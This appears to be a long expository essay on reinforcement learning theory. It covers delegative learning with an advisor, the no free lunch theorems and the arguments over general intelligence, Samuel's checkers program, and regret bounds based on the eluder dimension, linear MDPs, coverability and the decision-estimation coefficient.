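Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* also studies an agent that can hand over actions to an advisor. In a version that Cohen and colleagues describe, the environment is a finite MDP, and the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the advisor take it there. Its regret is finite if the advisor always has some chance of picking the best action. The agent never generalises, so the advisor must demonstrate every state-action pair that the agent will ever use. The agent can't apply this rule if histories never repeat.

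Kosoy also showed that a sensible advisor isn't enough in some environments. Suppose an environment gives no reward until the agent commits itself by taking action c, and then gives rewards for a limited time. In one version the rewards are proportional to the share of earlier actions that were a, and in another to the share that were b. A single wrong choice between a and b reduces the total reward very little, so a sensible advisor may choose between them by tossing a coin. The agent then can't learn from watching the advisor which version it is in, and by the time it can tell from the rewards, it can no longer change the shares.

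### Regret relative to beliefs

Whether an irreversible action counts as a failure depends partly on how we describe the agent's uncertainty. If we give each of Kosoy's two environments a prior probability of 1/2, average regret is T/2 whatever the agent does. But we can also describe the same situation as a single environment in which a fair coin toss determines where action A leads. Every policy then earns T/2 on average, so all policies have zero regret. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the general point that regret treats uncertainty about which environment the agent is in differently from chance within an environment.

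A *subjective regret bound* limits the agent's loss as judged by a set of beliefs, not by the true environment. In a discussion with Cohen about Markov decision processes, Kosoy argued that such a bound requires only some actions to be approximately recoverable, which Kosoy thinks is true of the real world. The weakness is that the beliefs may be wrong. An agent that is certain action A leads to the good state has no regret by its own beliefs when it takes A, even if it ends up in the bad state forever.

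Kosoy has also proposed starting from actions already known to be safe. The agent explores with these and may discover more safe actions, which let it explore further. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way. Kosoy expects that with a rich prior the agent could establish safety only approximately, and that guaranteeing any kind of optimality for agents that sometimes take risks would probably be computationally intractable. An agent that follows this approach strictly will never try some actions, including harmless ones that it cannot safely check.

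## What the no free lunch theorems rule out

An agent that avoids trying some actions has to predict their results from what it has already seen. The *no free lunch theorems* concern how well any method of prediction can do on cases it hasn't seen. David Wolpert published the best-known versions in the 1990s. The theorems are correct, but they rule out general intelligence only under a very demanding definition of "general". Some researchers have taken them as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

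### Every learner scores the same on average

Wolpert's theorem for supervised learning concerns *classification*. There is a finite set of inputs, and each has one label from a set Y. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the others. Its loss is the share of unseen inputs that it gets wrong. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the theorem in a simple form. If every possible labelling is equally likely, then every learner has an expected loss on the unseen inputs of

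(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels the loss is 1/2. With four, as when the label is the rewarded action on the switch panel, it is 3/4. Random guessing does equally well.

As on the panel with independent settings, seen labels carry no information about unseen ones, so any guess at an unseen label is right with probability 1/|Y|.

For example, the eight three-bit strings can each be labelled 0 or 1, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible labellings. Suppose the training data contain 000, 001 and 010 with the label 0, and 100 and 101 with the label 1. Each of these labels matches the string's first bit. The other three strings can be labelled in 2^3 = 8 ways. One learner copies the first bit, so it guesses 0 for 011 and 1 for 110 and 111. A contrarian learner guesses the opposite for all three.

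| True labels of 011, 110, 111 | Correct guesses, first-bit learner | Correct guesses, contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each learner gets 12 of its 24 guesses right, as would any other. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), he held that even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on data held back from training, has no more formal justification than choosing the method that does worst.

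### The uniform distribution does the work

Treating all labellings as equally likely amounts to assuming that experience is useless, so it is not a neutral starting point. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Almost all the labellings in Wolpert's average are patternless, as are almost all reward rules for the switches. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) prove in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, almost certainly no model of limited size can even fit the labels much better than chance.

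Real data differ from data with uniformly random labels. A model that gives high probability to the correct labels can compress them, because likely labels need fewer bits. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two standard image collections and most of a set of tabular datasets this way, counting the model as part of the compressed file. For the images, the savings were large enough to rule out uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence. The researchers argue that neural networks are also biased towards simple labellings.

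A non-uniform distribution doesn't guarantee a free lunch, since some symmetrical ones also make all learners equal. Suppose only the 128 labellings with an even number of 1s are possible, and all are equally likely. After five labels, four completions remain instead of eight, yet each unseen label is still as likely to be 0 as 1. A learner can't beat chance until it has seen seven labels, when the eighth becomes certain.

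Wolpert defended the uniform distribution by arguing that for every prior that favours one algorithm over another, there is a prior that favours the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument makes the same assumption about priors, because it treats them all as equally important. They argue that anyone who claims all algorithms are equivalent has to justify the uniform distribution, and that Wolpert never did.

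### A free lunch under the universal prior

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the uniform distribution with the universal prior, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. They proved that some learner then has an expected loss below 1/2. The result holds when the inputs are all the strings of n bits, each input has one of two labels, the learner has seen the labels of all but a fixed number k of the inputs, and n is large enough.

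In the proof, the learner guesses 1 for every remaining input if all the labels so far are 1. Otherwise it guesses 0 for all of them or 1 for all of them. The losses of these two strategies add up to 1, so one of them loses at most 1/2 on average. The labelling that gives every input a 1 is simple enough that its probability stays above a fixed level as n grows. At most 2^k − 1 other labellings match it on the inputs seen so far, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as n grows because a program must specify where the exceptions are. For large n, the gain from the simple labelling therefore outweighs any losses on the others.

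Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". The learner sees almost every label first, and it may beat chance by very little. Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its data. If the training inputs are a small random sample of all the inputs, the learner's error is at most about

2 × K / m

ignoring some smaller terms. K is the complexity of the labelling in bits, given the inputs, and m is the number of labels seen. If K is 500, then 100,000 labels bring the error down to about 1%. The number of inputs hardly matters, so roughly the same sample would do for a panel of 30 switches or 40. For random labels K is about as large as the number of inputs, and the bound is useless.

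The sample has to be random, or at least varied. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the 16 strings of four bits, with each string's first bit as its label. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. An agent that stays in one part of its environment risks the same mistake. Also, no program can always find the simplest labelling, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

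### Theorems that do not average

Other no free lunch theorems do not average over tasks. Belot (2020) calls these "absolute" and collects many of them in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* They all show that every learner fails on some task that another learner can master.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a textbook version for a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs. For any such learner, some labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4 over all inputs, seen and unseen. To see why, suppose the inputs are equally likely. At least half of them are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong when averaged over all labellings. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must be as bad as the average. The proof averages uniformly over labellings only to show that a bad one exists. Another learner that always outputs that bad labelling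 makes no errors on it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved an earlier version for programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. For any such program, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is wrong every time, but a second program that contains a copy of the first can predict the sequence perfectly. Lattimore and Hutter used the same trick to build an environment that never rewards a given agent.

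Belot shows that if success on a sequence of bits means making only finitely many prediction errors, every learner succeeds on infinitely many sequences but fails on a larger infinity of them. Every learner also has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite and succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. If errors need only become rare, a learner succeeds on many more sequences, but these are still exceptional in a topological sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding as many bits as they like to a sequence, and the second can always make the learner fail by adding long enough runs of bits that the learner will predict wrongly.

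Changing the prior can't remove these failures, because the prior is part of the learner. For each prior we choose, there is, by the theorem, a task on which the resulting learner fails. That task may be so improbable under the prior that the learner still does very well on average. The free lunch under the universal prior is therefore compatible with the absolute theorems.

Solomonoff's predictor eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. It avoids Putnam's argument because it is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that a predictor can learn every computable pattern or be computable, but not both. A bounded agent therefore cannot learn every pattern that some learner could.

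Belot proves that for any learner there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and on some more. The better learner combines the original with one that can handle the extra sequences, and switches between them after each error. So there is no best learner, but some are strictly better than others, and Wolpert's claim of equivalence does not hold in this setting.

### Does this rule out general intelligence?

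The AI researcher François Chollet cited the averaged theorem as proof that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objected in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem has little bearing on the real world, where the future resembles the past. MIRI also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who regards the theorem as a trivial fact about random problems.

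*The Relativity of AGI* gives a more careful version of the argument, tying generality to a distribution of tasks because an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do poorly on the rest. But the shortfall on each of the other tasks can be tiny when there are many of them. With 20 unseen binary labels, there are 1,048,576 possible completions. A learner that gets all 20 labels right in one completion needs to average only about 0.00001 fewer correct labels than chance across the others.

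What the theorems rule out depends on the meaning of "general". If it means optimal in every environment, the absolute theorems show that no computable learner qualifies. If it means able to learn any computable task given unlimited resources, Putnam's argument rules out any single program that learns from data alone, but not a learner that can also take advice about which hypotheses to consider. If it means competent across the tasks that occur, neither kind of theorem shows whether such a learner is possible, because neither includes any information about which tasks occur.

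AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, points out that humans do research and develop technology despite the theorems. A general AI has to do well only in our universe and can do badly in universes without the same structure. If the theorems ruled out competence across many real tasks, they would rule out human competence too, at least if human learning is also a procedure that maps data to conclusions.

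This reply needs to assume only that people do far better than chance on a great many tasks, including ones their ancestors never faced. The theorems don't stop a machine from doing the same. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans are general and suspect that people believe otherwise partly out of self-flattery. The reply works even if humans aren't general, because declining to call people or machines general doesn't limit what either can do.

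### What justifies a preference for simplicity?

A learner that prefers simple hypotheses does well if its tasks are simple, so we need a reason to expect simple tasks. David Hume argued in the 18th century that there is no good reason to expect past patterns to continue. We can't prove by logic that they will, because a world where they stop tomorrow involves no contradiction. We also can't infer it from the fact that they have continued so far, because that inference already assumes that past patterns continue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the no free lunch theorems as versions of the first half of this argument.

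Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, object to Goldblum and colleagues that the compressibility of past datasets doesn't by itself show that future ones will be compressible. They prove a no free lunch theorem for learning from earlier tasks. Suppose that every day we learn the label, 0 or 1, of each of the eight three-bit strings, and for 100 days each string's label is its first bit. If all sequences of daily labellings were equally likely beforehand, all 256 possible labellings are still equally likely on day 101.

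A toy model shows that evolution can't supply the missing reason. Each creature computes a fixed function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and it dies if it gives a wrong answer. If the original population contains every function equally often, only 1 in 19 of the creatures that survive three days will survive a new number on the fourth, which is no better than chance. Selection can favour simple functions in new cases only if they were more common in the original population.

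Statistical learning theory gives a reason to choose from a small set of hypotheses, because a hypothesis from a small set that fits the data well will probably fit new data about as well. But the theory doesn't determine which small set to use. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a learner that knows f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, in arithmetic that wraps around after 18. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, and the alternative f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit these values, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes more generally that we can justify a method relative to a set of hypotheses, but that no set has an absolute justification.

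Measuring simplicity by program length requires choosing a programming language, because the length depends on the language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a natural language, in which a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" language in which the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, another zero is more probable under the first language, but a one may be more probable under the second. Defenders of the universal prior reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate, but this is little help to a bounded agent, which has to act before then. Sterkenburg adds that two languages can give any particular sequence probabilities that differ by any factor.

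Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictor is reliable. The proof that it is reliable requires only that every computable hypothesis has some positive weight w. *Log loss* is higher the less probability a predictor gave to what happened. Over any sequence, the log loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the hypothesis's. With a weight of 2^(−100), the difference is at most 100 bits, whether the hypothesis is simple or not. Preferring simple hypotheses reduces the difference only when the best hypothesis is simple.

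Ebtekar and colleagues offer a justification that doesn't require the world to be simple. Their ideal learner favours *accessible* hypotheses, meaning those that a short program can produce from information the learner already has, such as software, books and earlier data. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. For example, a program containing next year's share prices would predict them better, but nobody can write one today. The argument avoids circularity because it shows only that no realistic alternative is much better, not that the ideal learner predicts well. However, the guarantee doesn't extend to bounded agents, because the ideal learner is uncomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that every *computable* predictor can do infinitely worse than some other computable predictor.

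Sterkenburg and Grünwald give up the search for one assumption that justifies all learning. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume was wrong to conclude that all inferences from experience need the same assumption just because each needs some assumption. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model that encodes the assumption for the task. We can then use learning theory to prove that an algorithm does well relative to its model, which is enough reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite.

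Whether the model is right then depends on the particular task. An engineer could open the switch panel and find that only switch 7 has a wire attached. Trusting that evidence requires further assumptions about wires, which need their own support, so Hume's problem remains. But the engineer can investigate those assumptions one at a time, without first showing that the whole world is simple.

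## How shared structure replaces visits

An agent that knows how situations are related can estimate the value of an action it has never tried. The usual way to build in such knowledge is *function approximation*. The agent computes values from a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, than there are state-action pairs, instead of keeping a separate entry for each pair. Each observation changes the parameters, which changes the estimates for many pairs at once.

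### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, compared two ways for a checkers program to learn. He estimated that there were about 10^40 possible choices of moves, far too many to try. Both versions of the program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions they could reach, and assumed that the opponent would play well.

The first version learned by saving each position it met, together with the score it had calculated by looking ahead. If a saved position came up at the end of a later three-move search, the program used the saved score, which already took account of three further moves. This gave it the benefit of looking six moves ahead while searching only three. Eventually its tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly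 improved. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement would need at least 20 times as many positions, which would take far too much playing time to collect.

The second version saved no positions. It scored a position by a weighted sum of 16 features, such as how freely each side could move, plus a fixed term for the difference in pieces. The program picked the 16 from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. After each of its moves, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to the others.

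After 28 games this version was a better-than-average player, and its memory needs did not grow with experience. It played a good middle game, where the first version was weak. But its openings stayed poor, and it had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel concluded that storing positions helps most when an action's results come much later or when a situation calls for a specialised technique, and that generalising helps most when there are very many possible positions and the results come soon.

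In a weighted sum, a feature adds the same amount to the score whatever the other features are. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the sum with "signature tables", which give a score to each combination of values for several features. He thought the new method was much better, although the program still couldn't beat checkers masters.

### Solving the switch panel

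The panel of 30 switches shows how large the saving can be. Suppose each action's reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of the switches, where x_i is 1 if switch i is on and 0 if it is off:

reward = c + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_30 x_30

Each action has its own constant and 30 weights, so there are 31 unknown numbers per action. If the rewards aren't random, the agent can find these numbers in 31 tries. It tries the action once with every switch off, which gives the constant, and once with each switch on by itself, which gives that switch's weight after subtracting the constant. Suppose action 3 earns 0.2 with every switch off, 0.5 with only switch 7 on, and 0.1 with only switch 12 on. The weights are 0.3 and −0.1, so the agent can calculate that the action earns 0.4 with both switches on.

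The four actions need 124 tries in total, which take about two minutes at one try a second. The results determine the values of all 4,294,967,296 state-action pairs. Trying every pair at the same rate would take 136 years.

The agent doesn't have to choose the settings, because 31 random ones almost always determine the weights too. Such an agent can learn the rule "Action 2 if switch 7 is on, otherwise action 1". Action 2 earns x_7, action 1 earns 1 − x_7, and the other two actions always earn nothing.

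The agent's choice of which settings to try matters more when the rewards are noisy. Suppose each reward includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that has tried the switches one at a time can predict the reward with all 30 on by adding the 30 single-switch results and subtracting 29 times the all-off result. The errors combine to a standard deviation of about 3, so the prediction is useless. If the agent instead fits the weights to 3,100 random settings per action, its typical error is about 0.01. That takes 12,400 rounds, or about three and a half hours.

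All this depends on the formula being able to represent the actual rewards. If an action earns a reward when exactly one of two switches is on, no weighted sum of single switches can represent its reward. The agent could add a term for every pair of switches, which raises the number of unknowns per action from 31 to 466. Adding triples raises it to 4,526. With a term for every combination, the formula can represent any reward rule, but it has 2^30 unknowns per action, as many as a table.

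A reward rule can also be simple but hard to learn. Suppose the agent now sets the switches itself and makes no other choice. One secret setting earns 1 and all the others earn nothing. Writing down the secret setting takes only 30 bits, far fewer than writing down 124 weights. But the agent can only try settings one by one, as with the 30-step combination lock that gives no feedback until the end. That takes about 537 million tries on average, or 17 years at one a second, so the saving has disappeared.

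### Cohen and Kosoy on unvisited states

In *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, Michael Cohen and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about this kind of inference. Cohen doubted that finite MDPs help much in designing strong agents. He argued that their main benefit is letting an agent store the value of each state, so that it doesn't evaluate the same plan twice. But he thought a strong agent would avoid searching most plans "even once", and would probably avoid repeat evaluations without needing a finite MDP.

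Kosoy guessed that Cohen was thinking only of algorithms with something like a uniform prior, which can't learn about a state without visiting it. They were partly discussing different problems, since Cohen was concerned with computation, meaning how many plans an agent has to think through, and Kosoy with experience. Samuel's program had the rules of checkers, so in principle it could have calculated the value of every position without playing a game, but it didn't have enough time. An agent at the switch panel has very little to compute but lacks data. Function approximation can help with both problems.

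Kosoy's best example was *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014). Its regret bound depends on the dimension of the agent's hypothesis class, which can be much smaller than the number of states and actions.

The bound assumes that the environment is drawn from the agent's prior, but a somewhat wrong prior does limited damage. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) shows this for problems where actions don't affect later situations. If the correct prior never gives any set of possibilities more than C times the probability that the agent's prior gives it, the agent's expected regret is at most C times what it would be if its own prior were correct. If the agent's prior rules out something that can happen, no finite C exists and the result gives no guarantee.

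### The eluder dimension

The dimension in these results is the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced to measure how much an agent can infer about one action from others. Take a class of possible reward functions and a tolerance ε. An action a is *ε-dependent* on the actions a_1, …, a_n if any two functions f and g in the class that satisfy

√[(f(a_1) − g(a_1))² + … + (f(a_n) − g(a_n))²] ≤ ε

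also differ by at most ε at a. In other words, functions that nearly agree on the earlier actions must nearly agree on the new one. Otherwise a is *ε-independent* of the earlier actions, and its reward can still surprise an agent that knows theirs. The eluder dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of all those before it, at some fixed tolerance no smaller than ε. The name refers to an imaginary opponent who shows the agent poorly understood actions for as long as possible. For the switch panel, "action" here means a setting together with an action.

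If the state-action pairs are unrelated, the eluder dimension is the number of pairs. For a weighted sum of d features, it is on the order of d log(1/ε).

To see how this limits regret, consider an agent that keeps every function that fits its data nearly as well as the best one. For any action, the gap between the highest and lowest predictions in this set measures the agent's uncertainty. If the set contains the true function and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, it loses at most that gap. Russo and Van Roy proved that the gap at the chosen action can exceed ε in at most

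(4β/ε² + 1) × d_E

rounds, where d_E is the eluder dimension and β measures how loose a fit the agent accepts. The number of available actions doesn't appear.

Osband and Van Roy extended the argument to MDPs. After T steps, expected regret is of order

√(d_K d_E T)

up to logarithms and some constants. The *Kolmogorov dimension*, d_K, measures how quickly the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class grows as the approximation gets finer. With d weights, both dimensions are about d, so regret is of order d√T. For the switch panel with noisy linear rewards, d is 124. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss falls to 0.05 after about 6 million rounds, or 71 days. The similar calculation for a table gave 1.7 trillion rounds.

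The agent in this theorem uses *posterior sampling*. At the start of each episode it draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, works out the best policy for that environment, and follows it until the episode ends. An environment that the agent is unsure about will sometimes come up in the draw, so the agent explores without a separate rule for exploration. The theorem counts only experience and leaves out the computation needed to work out the best policy, which may be large.

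The number of states no longer appears in the bound, but one of the constants can bring back some of the difficulty. The bound has one term for learning the rewards and another for learning what follows each action. Osband and Van Roy multiply the second term by a number that measures how much the agent's future reward can change when its expected next state changes slightly. That number is large in environments where tiny differences have large consequences.

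Actual performance is often better than these bounds guarantee. Russo and Van Roy simulated a problem with 100 actions, each described by 10 features, and averaged the results of 5,000 trials. Over 1,000 rounds, posterior sampling had a regret of 97.5. An optimistic algorithm that chose actions using a proven confidence bound had a regret of 339.7, because that confidence bound was too loose.

### Why acting is harder than predicting

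The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, learning theory's standard measure of how hard a class of functions is to learn, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It determines roughly how many examples a learner needs to predict the labels of further inputs from the same source. Russo and Van Roy showed with an example that it can't play the same role for an agent.

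Suppose one of n actions earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, as with the secret switch setting. The class of possible reward functions has VC dimension 1, because it can give either label to any single action but can't label two actions 1 at once. A learner that only has to predict the rewards of randomly chosen actions has an easy task, because if it always predicts 0, it is wrong on average once in n times, and less often as n grows.

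To get the reward, an agent has to find the one action for which that prediction is wrong. Russo and Van Roy give the eluder dimension as n, though strictly it is n − 1, because after n − 1 failures only the right action is left. The expected regret of posterior sampling grows in proportion to n. If the actions are all the numbers between 0 and 1, and the rewarded one is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the agent will never find it.

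The VC dimension and the eluder dimension treat lucky observations differently. If the agent happens to try the rewarded action, it learns the reward of every other action at once, and the VC dimension is small because such an observation is possible. The eluder dimension is small only if the agent is certain to learn something useful. A predictor can ignore a case that makes up a billionth of its data, but an agent that does so gets no reward if all the reward is in that case.

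### Linear Markov decision processes

In a problem with many steps, an agent must also generalise about where its actions lead. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, showed how it can do this in a *linear MDP*. The agent knows d features, φ_1(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a), for each state-action pair. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and so is the probability of each next state:

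P(s′ | s, a) = φ_1(s, a) μ_1(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′)

The agent doesn't know the functions μ_1, …, μ_d. In the simplest case, the features are never negative and add up to 1. The world then has d basic ways to respond, each with its own probabilities for the next state, and every state-action pair is a mixture of them in known proportions.

With infinitely many states, each μ_i may need infinitely many numbers to describe it. But the agent doesn't have to learn them. If V(s′) is the value of the next state under some policy, the expected future value of a pair is

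φ_1(s, a) × [sum of μ_1(s′)V(s′) over s′] + … + φ_d(s, a) × [sum of μ_d(s′)V(s′) over s′]

Each bracket is a single number that doesn't depend on s or a. Under any policy, the value of every state-action pair is therefore a weighted sum of its features, so the agent needs to estimate only d weights for each step of the episode.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm starts each episode by working backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the weights to its past data by least squares, using the reward plus the best estimated value of the next state as the target. It then adds a bonus to each pair's estimate, which is large if the pair's features are unlike those the agent has met and small if the agent could reconstruct them from familiar ones. An agent with a table gives a bonus to every pair it has rarely tried, whereas this algorithm may give almost no bonus to a pair the agent has never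 tried, because it already has enough data on the same combination of features.

With H steps per episode and T steps in all, the regret is of order

√(d³H³T)

up to logarithms, whatever the number of states and actions. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states either, though it does grow with the number of actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a lower bound of order Hd√T, so no algorithm can avoid a cost that grows in proportion to the number of features.

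Any finite MDP is a linear MDP if each state-action pair has its own feature. There are then SA features, one per pair, so the bound again depends on the number of states and is worse than the best tabular bounds. The gain comes entirely from having a short list of features that describes both the rewards and the transitions, and the agent must have that list at the start.

Jin and colleagues also bounded the regret when the list is slightly wrong. If the true transition probabilities are within ζ of a linear model, the regret bound gains a term of order ζdHT. This term grows in proportion to time, so more data can't remove it. With 100 features, 10 steps per episode and an error of only 0.0001, it allows a permanent loss of about 0.1 per step, ignoring constants, where the largest possible reward per step is 1. If we drop the assumption about transitions and assume only that the best policy's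 values are linear in the features, an agent may need exponentially many samples.

### Coverability

Another way to avoid counting states is to ask how many different places the agent's policies can lead to. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) starts from research on agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Such an agent needs data with good *coverage*. To measure coverage, take the probability that a policy visits a state-action pair at a given step and divide it by the pair's share of the data for that step. A probability of 0.2 and a share of 0.01, for example, give a ratio of 20. Coverage is good if this ratio is small for every policy, step and pair. A pretrained model can provide a similar kind of coverage.

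The *coverability* of an environment, C_cov, is the largest such ratio when the data are as good as possible. Xie and colleagues proved that it can also be calculated without reference to data. At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest.

The original switch panel has a coverability of 4. Each setting comes up with probability 1/2^30 whatever the agent does, and the agent can then choose any of four actions, so the total over all pairs is 2^32/2^30. If the agent sets the switches itself, it can reach any of the 2^30 settings with certainty, so the coverability is about 1.07 billion.

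Xie and colleagues analysed an existing algorithm that keeps every value function consistent with its data and follows the one that promises the most reward. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, its regret after T episodes is of order

H × √(C_cov × T × log|F|)

up to further logarithms. |F| is the number of value functions that the agent considers possible. The agent doesn't need the ideal dataset, or even to know what it would contain.

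The proof shows why the agent needn't visit every state-action pair. Xie and colleagues count a pair as well explored once the agent's past policies have had a high enough total probability of visiting it, so a pair can qualify even if the agent has never visited it. The other pairs needn't qualify, because the agent's policies rarely visit them and together they add at most 2C_cov to the regret for each step of the episode.

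The number of states can reappear in either C_cov or log|F|. The table compares three versions of the panel, and the linear version uses 32 bits for each weight.

| Version of the panel | Bits needed to specify the reward rule | Eluder dimension | Coverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings unrelated, one rewarded action in each | 2.1 billion | 3.2 billion | 4 |
| Rewards linear in the switches | 3,968 | about 124, times a logarithm | 4 |
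| Agent sets the switches, one secret setting | 30 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |

The regret bound depends on the product of the number of bits and the coverability. This product is large when the settings are unrelated, because the agent has far too many rules to choose between, even though it can reach every pair easily. It is also large with a secret setting, where there are few rules but too many places to look. Only the linear version has a small product. Ignoring constants and the extra logarithms, its average loss falls to 0.05 after about 4.4 million rounds, close to the 6 million obtained from the eluder dimension.

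Coverability is especially useful when an agent sees much irrelevant detail. A video game may have an enormous number of possible screen images but only a few hundred underlying situations. If each image belongs to exactly one situation, the coverability is at most the number of situations multiplied by the number of actions. This bound also holds if the images contain things that change by themselves, such as passing clouds. The agent still has to learn which images belong to which situation, and log|F| includes the difficulty of learning this.

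The result relies on a strong assumption called *Bellman completeness*: for any value function that the agent considers possible at the next step, the exact values it implies for the current step must also form a function that the agent considers possible. For the original switch panel, which has no later steps, this means that the agent's class contains the true reward function. In longer problems the assumption is much more demanding. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* points out that adding one function to a class can make the assumption false, even though a larger class ought to make the truth easier to represent. The essay lists as an open problem whether low coverability is enough when the class merely contains the true values, though it is enough if the agent can return at will to states it has already seen.

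An agent that has to explore needs more than good coverage of the best policy. A dataset that covers the best policy always exists, since we could record that policy running, so we can't use its existence to tell easy environments from hard ones.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The eluder dimension, linear MDPs and coverability all give conditions under which an agent can learn quickly, but none of these conditions is necessary. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) looked for a measure that gives both upper and lower bounds on regret.

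Their agent has a class of possible models of its environment and assumes that the true one is among them. In each round it makes a decision, which may be a whole policy for an episode, and then sees what happens. Suppose its current best guess is the model G. The agent chooses probabilities for its decisions, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the true model M to make the following quantity as large as possible:

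(expected regret under M) − γ × (expected difference between what M and G predict the agent will see)

Suppose an agent has a guess G at the true model and wants to minimise its regret minus γ times the difference between the true model and G. The *decision-estimation coefficient* is the smallest value of this quantity that the agent can guarantee for the least favourable G. The difference is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two models predict the same observations with the same probabilities and 2 if no observation is possible under both. γ sets how much regret the agent will accept in exchange for information. If the coefficient is small, then whatever the true model is, the agent either does well or sees something that G did not lead it to expect.

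Two of Foster and colleagues' examples show how the coefficient depends on what actions have in common. With A unrelated actions and noisy rewards, the coefficient is about A/γ. If each try reveals the reward that every action would have earned, it is about 1/γ, however many actions there are. The corresponding regrets are of order √(AT) and √T, which differ by a factor of 65,536 when there are 4,294,967,296 actions.

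In the version of the panel with a secret setting, a decision is informative only if it is the right one. Compare each possible secret setting with a guess that no setting pays. The agent has at best a one in 2^30 chance of hitting a setting that the opponent picks at random, so the coefficient is at least

1 − (1 + 2γ)/2^30

This stays close to 1 unless γ is in the hundreds of millions. The agent has to accept enormous regret before it can expect to learn where the reward is.

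Foster and colleagues proved a general lower bound on regret. For any γ, take the smaller of γ and T times the coefficient. Regret must be at least roughly the largest value this can take as γ varies. The coefficient in this bound compares only models close to the guess. With A unrelated actions, T × A/γ equals γ when γ is √(AT), which gives the regret above. They also describe an algorithm that comes close to this limit. In each round, it estimates the model from past data, finds the decision probabilities that achieve the coefficient for that estimate, and draws a decision from them. With the best choice of γ, its regret is at most roughly the larger of T × the coefficient and γ × log|M|, where |M| is the number of models in the class.

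Having more states matters here only if it makes decisions less informative or the model harder to estimate. It does for an arbitrary finite MDP, where the coefficient grows with the number of states and actions, but it may not for a class of closely related models.

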